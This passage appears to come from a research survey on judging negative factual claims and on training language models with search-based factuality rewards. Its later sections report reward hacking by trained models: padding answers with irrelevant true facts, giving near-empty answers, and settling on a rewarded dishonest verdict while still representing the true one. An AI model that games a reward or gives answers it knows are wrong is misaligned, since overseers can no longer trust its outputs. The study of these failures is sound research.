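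*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) shows how to word such a claim. After the AI system Aristotle solved the problem, a forum member called KoishiChan looked for an earlier solution and found none. The paper says that no prior literature had been found "as of the date of this writing" and that some could still exist. It adds that KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first. This record suggests a high refutation rate, so KoishiChan's failed search counts for more than one by somebody with no such successes.

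### When a list is complete enough

A complete list can settle some negative claims without such hedging. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two verdicts for a question whose answer doesn't appear in the evidence. "Certified negative" means that the evidence covers everything the question asks about, so the answer is no. "Unknown" means that the evidence is incomplete, or that nobody can tell whether it is complete.

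Their condition for a certified negative is that the evidence must be complete for the scope it covers, and that scope must contain the full scope of the question. In one example, the question is whether any paper at an invented conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The example has three versions, all with the same list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the titles come from the official index of the whole conference, the answer is a certified negative. If they come from the official index of the main track, or from the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown.

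A complete list can confirm a negative claim only if it covers the claim's entity, period and attribute. A full list of one town's councillors from 1950 to 1980 can establish that Ruth Ellery didn't sit on that council in those years, but not that she never held office, since she might have served earlier, in another town or on a school board. When the list does cover the claim, it counts as ordinary supporting evidence, so even a judge that requires support can pass the claim.

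Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models on 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples. The examples in each pair had the same question and listed facts, and differed only in the description of the evidence's coverage. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of "unknown" cases that the model wrongly certified, and the second is the share of certifiable cases that it wrongly called unknown.

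| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels only | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| The rule as well | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| The rule and step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |

Stating the rule helped, but the models still often failed when the text only implied how complete its coverage was. In one pair, one version took its titles from a "master index" and the other from a "highlights digest". Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models identified partial sources like the digest as partial in only 7% to 22% of cases. When the text stated its coverage explicitly, they judged both versions of a pair correctly at least 95% of the time.

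Some of these labels are debatable, since a real master index may have gaps. The test on real conference proceedings avoids part of that problem. Its questions covered two collections of papers, and the models saw either one complete collection or a partial selection from both. With the rule and reasoning, all three models correctly answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time when shown the single collection. When shown the partial selection, Qwen did so 67% of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%. Larger models may do better, but a judge's usual evidence is much closer to the partial selection, because search results seldom indicate what they leave out.

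### Counting missing support as refutation

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an empty search the opposite way, to refute a claim. They collected 718 claims about proteins, genes, planets and atomic nuclei from five expert-curated databases. One example is "CSK directly activates SRC", where CSK and SRC are proteins. Under their rules, a judge answers "refute" if the evidence contradicts the claim or if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. The judge answers "uncertain" if there is relevant evidence but it doesn't settle the matter.

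They justify this by the burden of proof. Scientists don't accept a claim until evidence establishes it, and "refute" here means that the evidence doesn't justify accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. VeriScore merges the same two outcomes but calls them "unsupported", which is less likely to mislead readers.

The rule suits these databases because a true claim needed at least two supporting publications in one set and at least five agreeing papers in another, so a good search should find support for it. With s at 0.95 and d at 0.30, for instance, an empty search lowers the probability that a claim is true from 0.50 to 0.07. A judge using the same rule would wrongly refute the claim that Ellery was deputy clerk in 1962, which is true but unpublished.

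The rule also fails on negative claims. A thorough search finds support for neither "Ansel Corvane won the Halvern Medal" nor "Ansel Corvane never won the Halvern Medal", so both count as refuted under the rule. The 718 claims avoid this problem because each is a claim that something exists or happens.

The result therefore depends on how thorough the search is. On 406 of the protein claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the database label 60.3% of the time when given one abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2% when given five abstracts from a simple search. In both cases it answered "refute" too often, because it treated a lack of support in a few abstracts as a lack of support in the literature. The team's agent, ProClaim, stores the facts it finds and uses a small trained model to determine whether they suffice. It agreed with the labels on 78% to 80% of these claims. In a smaller comparison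 across all five databases, Ai and colleagues found 77% agreement with the trained stopping rule and 65% when the agent was told to use a fixed number of rounds.

The rules in this section differ mainly in what they take for granted about the documents.

| Rule | Verdict when the search finds nothing either way | What must be true for the verdict to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Novel, if the model decides it has searched enough | Any overlapping paper would appear in the results, with the overlap visible in its abstract |
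| CoI-Agent | Novel | The search works, and a few queries would find any earlier version |
| Min and colleagues | Certified negative if coverage is complete, otherwise unknown | The source really is as complete as it says |
| Ai and colleagues | Refute, if the search was thorough | True claims leave support in the literature |

Only the rule from Min and colleagues makes the judge check its assumption before giving a verdict. However, a judge following it could almost never certify an idea as new, because no index holds every paper. For claims of novelty, "no earlier paper found" is a better verdict than "novel" or "unknown" if it comes with a description of the search.

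### The record a negative verdict should carry

That description should let a reader work out which counterexamples the search could have found. The table gives two invented examples.

| Entry | "Ruth Ellery never sat on her town council" | "No earlier paper proposed this training method" |
|---|---|---|
| Sources searched | The council's full list of members, 1900–1990, which covers her whole life | Semantic Scholar, titles and abstracts |
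| Queries | Every entry, under both her married and maiden names | Six wordings of the idea, first 50 results for each |
| Date of the search | 3 June 2026 | 3 June 2026 |
| Counterexamples it would have found | Any term she served | Papers whose abstracts describe the method in similar words |
| Counterexamples it could have missed | A term that the clerk failed to record | Papers that describe it only in the main text, in another language or as a case of something more general |
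| Verdict | Supported | No earlier paper found |

The program running the model should record the sources, queries and dates of each search, because the model's own account may be wrong. Min and colleagues had models fill in a short certificate stating the scope of the question, the scope of the evidence and whether one covered the other. Gemma still wrongly certified 56% of the "unknown" cases. The certificates did help to locate the mistakes, since the most common first error for all three models was misdescribing what the evidence covered. Beel and colleagues recommend that AI research systems publish full logs with timestamps, which takes little extra work because the program already handles every query.

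The record can also include the results of a test with planted claims. To test a novelty search, a designer can reword papers known to be in the index, as Liu and colleagues did, and record how many the search found, for example 45 of 50.

The date of a search matters most in fields that move quickly. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a benchmark of 110 solved and 90 open mathematical problems. For 76 of the solved problems, it reports evidence of a solution dating from after 30 June 2026. A flawless search for those solutions in June could still have given an answer that was out of date by October.

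## Training a model against a judge that passes what it cannot refute

When a judge's verdicts serve as the reward, the model in training learns to write whatever the judge passes. A contradiction-only judge fails a claim only if the claim is false and the search refutes it. If the claim is false with probability e and the refutation rate is d, then:

P(pass) = 1 − ed

The formula assumes that the judge never refutes a true claim.

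Suppose a model writing a biography can fill a sentence with either of two details. One is a well-documented date, which the model gets wrong 10% of the time (e = 0.1) and the judge can usually check (d = 0.9). It passes 91% of the time. The other is the person's role on a minor committee, which the model gets wrong half the time (e = 0.5) and the judge can rarely check (d = 0.05). It passes 97.5% of the time, so the reward favours the detail that is five times as likely to be false. Even a committee role the model had invented would pass 95% of the time.

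If training raised the share of uncheckable details from 20% to 80%, the share of true details would fall from 82% to 58%. The pass rate would rise from 92.3% to 96.2%, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

If we ignore misleading support, a judge that requires support passes a claim with probability (1 − e)s, where s is the confirmation rate. The table compares the two judges using illustrative values.

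| Claim | e | d | s | Contradiction-only judge passes | Support-required judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe general fact | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 99% | 98% |
| Checkable detail | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 91% | 85.5% |
| Uncheckable detail | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 97.5% | 5% |
| Invented detail | 1.00 | 0.05 | None | 95% | 0% |

A reward that requires supporting evidence gives the model almost no credit for inventing details. But it gives the most credit for safe facts, including those that are trivial or don't answer the question.

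The result also depends on how the reward combines claims. If one contradiction fails a whole answer, an answer with n independent claims passes a contradiction-only judge with probability (1 − ed)ⁿ, which is 6% for 30 checkable details. Keeping only 14 of them raises this to 27%, and replacing all 30 with uncheckable details raises it to 47%. An answer of "I don't know" always passes. So training rewards the model both for saying less and for saying things nobody can check, and we can't tell from this arithmetic which it will learn.

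### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Chen, Asai and colleagues, is the most direct test of a contradiction-only reward. It introduced Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). The reward r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one.

Training maximises the average of r(x, y) − β × KL. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model before this training (the base model). β sets how strongly training penalises this change.

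The model writes eight answers to each prompt. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers get the same score, the reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

The judge is Qwen3-32B, a language model that receives eight retrieved passages for each answer. Its instructions list wrong dates, names and causes as errors, but the judge does not penalize the model being trained for details that no passage mentions.

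To save time, the team searched the web before training began. For each prompt, they sent a reference answer to Google and stored up to ten of the pages it returned. During training, the judge could read only those pages. This probably makes the judge less likely to refute claims about anything the reference answer didn't mention. For example, if the reference answer didn't mention a Halvern Medal, the team never searched for one. Chen, Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the stored pages may miss some information, but expect them to expose most errors.

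### What the training changed

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. Lower is better in every row except the last. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained a copy of the model with VeriScore, the score that requires support, as the reward.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
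| Hallucinated claims, WildHallucinations | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Average of the two | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong short answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| Win rate for general helpfulness, AlpacaEval | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

The first three rows come from an evaluation that requires claims to be supported. Qwen3-8B did much better on this measure, whereas a model that had switched to uncheckable claims would have done worse. The drift towards uncheckable claims that the incentive calculation predicts did not appear.

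The model mostly learned to make fewer claims. The average number per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from 21.2 per biography to 5.0.

The model learned to answer "I don't know" to short questions when the instructions allowed it. It gave that answer to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which cover people and things of varying fame. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the instructions required a guess, it got 20.6% of all the questions right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the training hadn't reduced its knowledge.

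### Why the drift may not have appeared

Under Binary RAR, adding a claim can only lower an answer's chance of passing, and the judge can't refute a claim that the model leaves out. Leaving out a doubtful date is also a smaller change to the model's behaviour than learning which details nobody can check. The KL penalty discourages large changes, and the team stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

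The team also dropped training prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents, which left prompts where false claims were easier to refute. This made the reward cleaner but removed many of the obscure subjects on which a judge that only looks for contradictions is weakest. The model therefore had little chance to learn that claims about such subjects almost always pass.

The evaluation included some obscure subjects through WildHallucinations, which emphasises rare people, places and things, and the hallucination rate fell there too. But Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't separate the results by how much had been written about each subject. The experiment shows that a model trained mainly on documented subjects didn't start inventing details about rarer ones, but not what would happen if the training prompts were about obscure people such as town clerks.

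The totals could also hide a milder form of drift. The evaluation combines contradicted and inconclusive claims, so the 5.0 unsupported claims left in each biography could be either. If training mostly removed the claims that pages contradicted, the remaining errors would be harder to refute than the original ones, even though there were far fewer of them. Counting the two kinds separately before and after training would show whether this happened.

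On obscure subjects, the model might also learn very little from the reward in either direction. If each of eight answers contains one uncheckable detail from the earlier example, all eight pass 82% of the time. When they do, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

### How models exploited the reward

With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), Binary RAR produced very short answers that contained few errors because they contained little information, and the AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The paper lists 0.001 for its main runs with the eight-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for those with a smaller model, so the exploit may have depended on the model.

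*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same kind of failure, in which models avoid hallucinations by reducing the density of information in their answers.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a reward that is closer to the incentive calculation. Conflict-only VeriScore splits an answer into claims and sets the reward to the percentage of claims that the documents don't contradict. They expected this reward to be less sensitive to failed retrieval, because every answer gets the same full score when the documents are irrelevant.

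The model exploited this reward by adding correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Such padding raises the percentage of statements that are correct, but under Binary RAR it can't make up for a contradiction elsewhere in the answer.

The padding consisted of true statements, although invented details would have raised the percentage just as well. Safe general facts pass slightly more often in the table above, and a model trained on human writing can produce them easily. So in the closest available test of a reward that checks individual claims only for contradictions, the model drifted towards irrelevant facts rather than fabricated ones.

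Two other variants failed. Converting VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score with a 50% threshold left it sensitive to writing style. Having the judge rate the whole answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the judge's preference for certain styles.

### Support-required rewards and off-topic facts

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with VeriScore as part of the reward. In an early run, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly every claim had support, but the answer contained almost nothing about Wildes.

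The team's full reward adds two terms to the share of supported claims. If an answer contains T claims, of which F have support, the reward is:

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a language model prefers the answer to the base model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The table shows the results of changing the weights λ and μ. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

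| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

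Adding the detail term improved both factual measures but made the answers less useful. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues examined these answers, they found more general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding a relevance term instead slightly lowered measured accuracy and raised the win rate above 50%.

The relevance term addresses one weakness of a support-required judge. It would do less for a contradiction-only judge, because an invented prize can be relevant to a chemist's biography. A language model comparing two biographies might prefer the one with the prize, unless it knew or could check that the prize didn't exist.

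### Whether the gains hold up

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with both kinds of reward as baselines for their own method. Their measure, VeriScore F1, combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, so a model can't score well just by saying very little. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
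|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Binary RAR helped Llama considerably but hardly changed Qwen3-8B, the model that improved a lot in the original paper. Qwen3-8B's score on biographies went from 39.90 to 40.05. That score should have risen clearly if the model had kept its supported claims while dropping three-quarters of the unsupported ones, so the rerun probably didn't reproduce that effect. Luo and colleagues may have tuned the baselines less carefully than their own method. Still, their results show no sign that the contradiction-only reward made answers less factual than the support-required reward did.

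In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be factual, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* but not Binary RAR. They could not fully reproduce any of them, and when they trained the same base model with each method, none substantially improved it.

Amatya and colleagues' failure to reproduce the results of *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is weak evidence against the paper, because they gave the model only a tenth of the published training and updated a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9% in their run, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%.

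In a more informative analysis of the rewards, they found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with this method, and its reward rose with the number of such claims. The 36% rate was still the lowest among the methods that produced long answers; the highest was about 46%. So the method rewards filler, but this short run doesn't show that training with it produced more filler. Another method, FAITH, got the highest share of supported claims on biographies by answering in a single sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

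Two of the authors also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A support-required reward built on it would seldom credit an unsupported claim, but it would often penalize a model for a supported one. When the team checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers.

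### Rewards that overrate answers

Some judge errors do more damage in training than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares studies of models trained with faulty verifiers, mostly in areas such as mathematics and code. Random errors mainly slowed training. When a verifier wrongly passed answers in a way the model could exploit, real performance stopped improving or collapsed. A contradiction-only judge probably makes exploitable errors, because it passes false claims far more reliably on some subjects than on others.

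*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (V, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a program could calculate every answer's true score. A small language model explained why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and a good explanation cited only the features that determined the decision.

One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowered the score, so the model learned to cite nearly every feature. In one run, its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the verifier reported 0.940. Training with the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

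The team calls a verifier optimistic if it overrates answers on average and pessimistic if it underrates them. For the same amount of error in ranking answers, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The size of the damage didn't replicate, falling from 0.218 in the original experiments to between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs, though the direction was always the same.

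These experiments involved access policies rather than web searches, so they are only an analogy for search-based judges. A judge that checks only for contradictions can't detect that a claim lacks support, much as this verifier couldn't detect that a cited feature was unnecessary. Both overrate answers, and both let the model add material without affecting its score.

V and colleagues also propose a test that a developer can run before training. It measures a verifier's "selection error", the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two answers, with a tie counting as one half. Suppose a contradiction-only judge never refutes true claims and refutes false ones at rate d. Given one true and one false claim, its selection error is (1 − d)/2, which is 0.05 when d is 0.90 and 0.49 when d is 0.02.

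A verifier that checked only the final decision, not the reasons for it, had a selection error of 0.504. It soon gave every answer full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. If a contradiction-only judge behaves similarly on obscure subjects, it would be of little use for training a model on them, even if the model never learned to exploit it.

### Paying for a verdict without evidence

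Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, examine a training setup that rewards one verdict without a check. In one of their tasks, a model reads a program and says whether it is correct or buggy. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward of r if the program does fail on that input. If it answers "correct", it receives a reward of b without any check. This resembles a contradiction-only judge, because tests can reveal a bug but can't establish that there are none.

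On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" always gets a reward of b. The honest answer gets a reward of r only if the model finds an input that exposes the bug, which it does with probability p. The honest answer therefore gets a higher reward on average when pr is greater than b. For one coding model, p was 0.735 before training, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven conditions, using programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. The honest answer never collapsed in runs above the threshold. It also survived in some runs slightly below, because training improved the model's evidence before the dishonest answer took over. In a control group, where the reward for the honest answer was random regardless of the quality of the evidence, the honest answer collapsed in all nine runs below the threshold.

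In the logic puzzles, the collapsed models still distinguished true from false internally. A simple classifier fitted to the models' internal activity before training still separated the two kinds of puzzle well. The models had learned to give the rewarded answer, even where they still represented the right one. A model trained on a contradiction-only judge's verdicts could likewise keep using an invented detail that it had reason to doubt.

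The same reasoning suggests a reward between the two kinds of judge. Let it pay r for a supported claim, b for an undecided one and nothing for a refuted one. With the values used earlier, the expected payments are:

- **Checkable detail:** 0.855r + 0.055b
- **Uncheckable detail:** 0.05r + 0.925b

If r equals b, these are the contradiction-only pass rates, 0.91 and 0.975. The checkable detail earns more once r exceeds about 1.08 times b. A fairly small bonus for support would therefore reverse the preference in this example, while a true but obscure claim would still earn something. The necessary bonus depends on e, s and d, which vary by subject, so a cautious designer would set b well below r.

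Rewarding the answer backed by evidence too heavily can cause a different problem. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised pr/b to 3, two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74%. In factual writing, the equivalent is probably the filler that models write when trained on VeriScore rewards, because safe facts are the easiest way to earn the bonus for support.

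Binary RAR already rewards one response that needs no evidence, because "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer. The model therefore has an incentive to abstain whenever an answer has any chance of failing. Qwen3-8B did abstain much more often after training, and the KL penalty is probably one reason it still answered some questions.

### Finding errors that the reward can't show

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. A contradiction-only judge that never refutes a true claim fits this description. Training on such a verifier can raise the share of correct answers, lower it, or do first one and then the other. This share falls whenever the shift from correct to wrong among accepted answers outweighs the gain from having more answers accepted.

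In a simulation, correctness improved when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong. This suggests that a contradiction-only reward would be riskier for a model that already invents many obscure details than for one that rarely does.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of each answer, and every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows that reward and correctness can differ this much, but it doesn't measure how often they do, because the team planted the shortcut and showed the model examples of it beforehand.

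The paper also proves that even a complete training record can't reveal this problem. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one training run and some are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same scores in both, the runs produce the same answers, rewards and model updates, so no program that reads only the record can tell them apart.

If a search-based judge records whether it passed each claim because it found support or because it found nothing, a developer can track the share of passed claims that had support during training. If that share fell while the reward rose, it would be an early sign that the model is drifting towards claims the judge can't check. Binary RAR's judge doesn't record this, since it gives the same explanation for every answer it passes.

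Moya and colleagues' own remedy is to have someone check a sample of the accepted answers for correctness, then adjust the training to make the wrong ones less likely. In the digit task, checking every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and checking a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. Digits are easy to check, but checking an obscure claim may require a visit to an archive.
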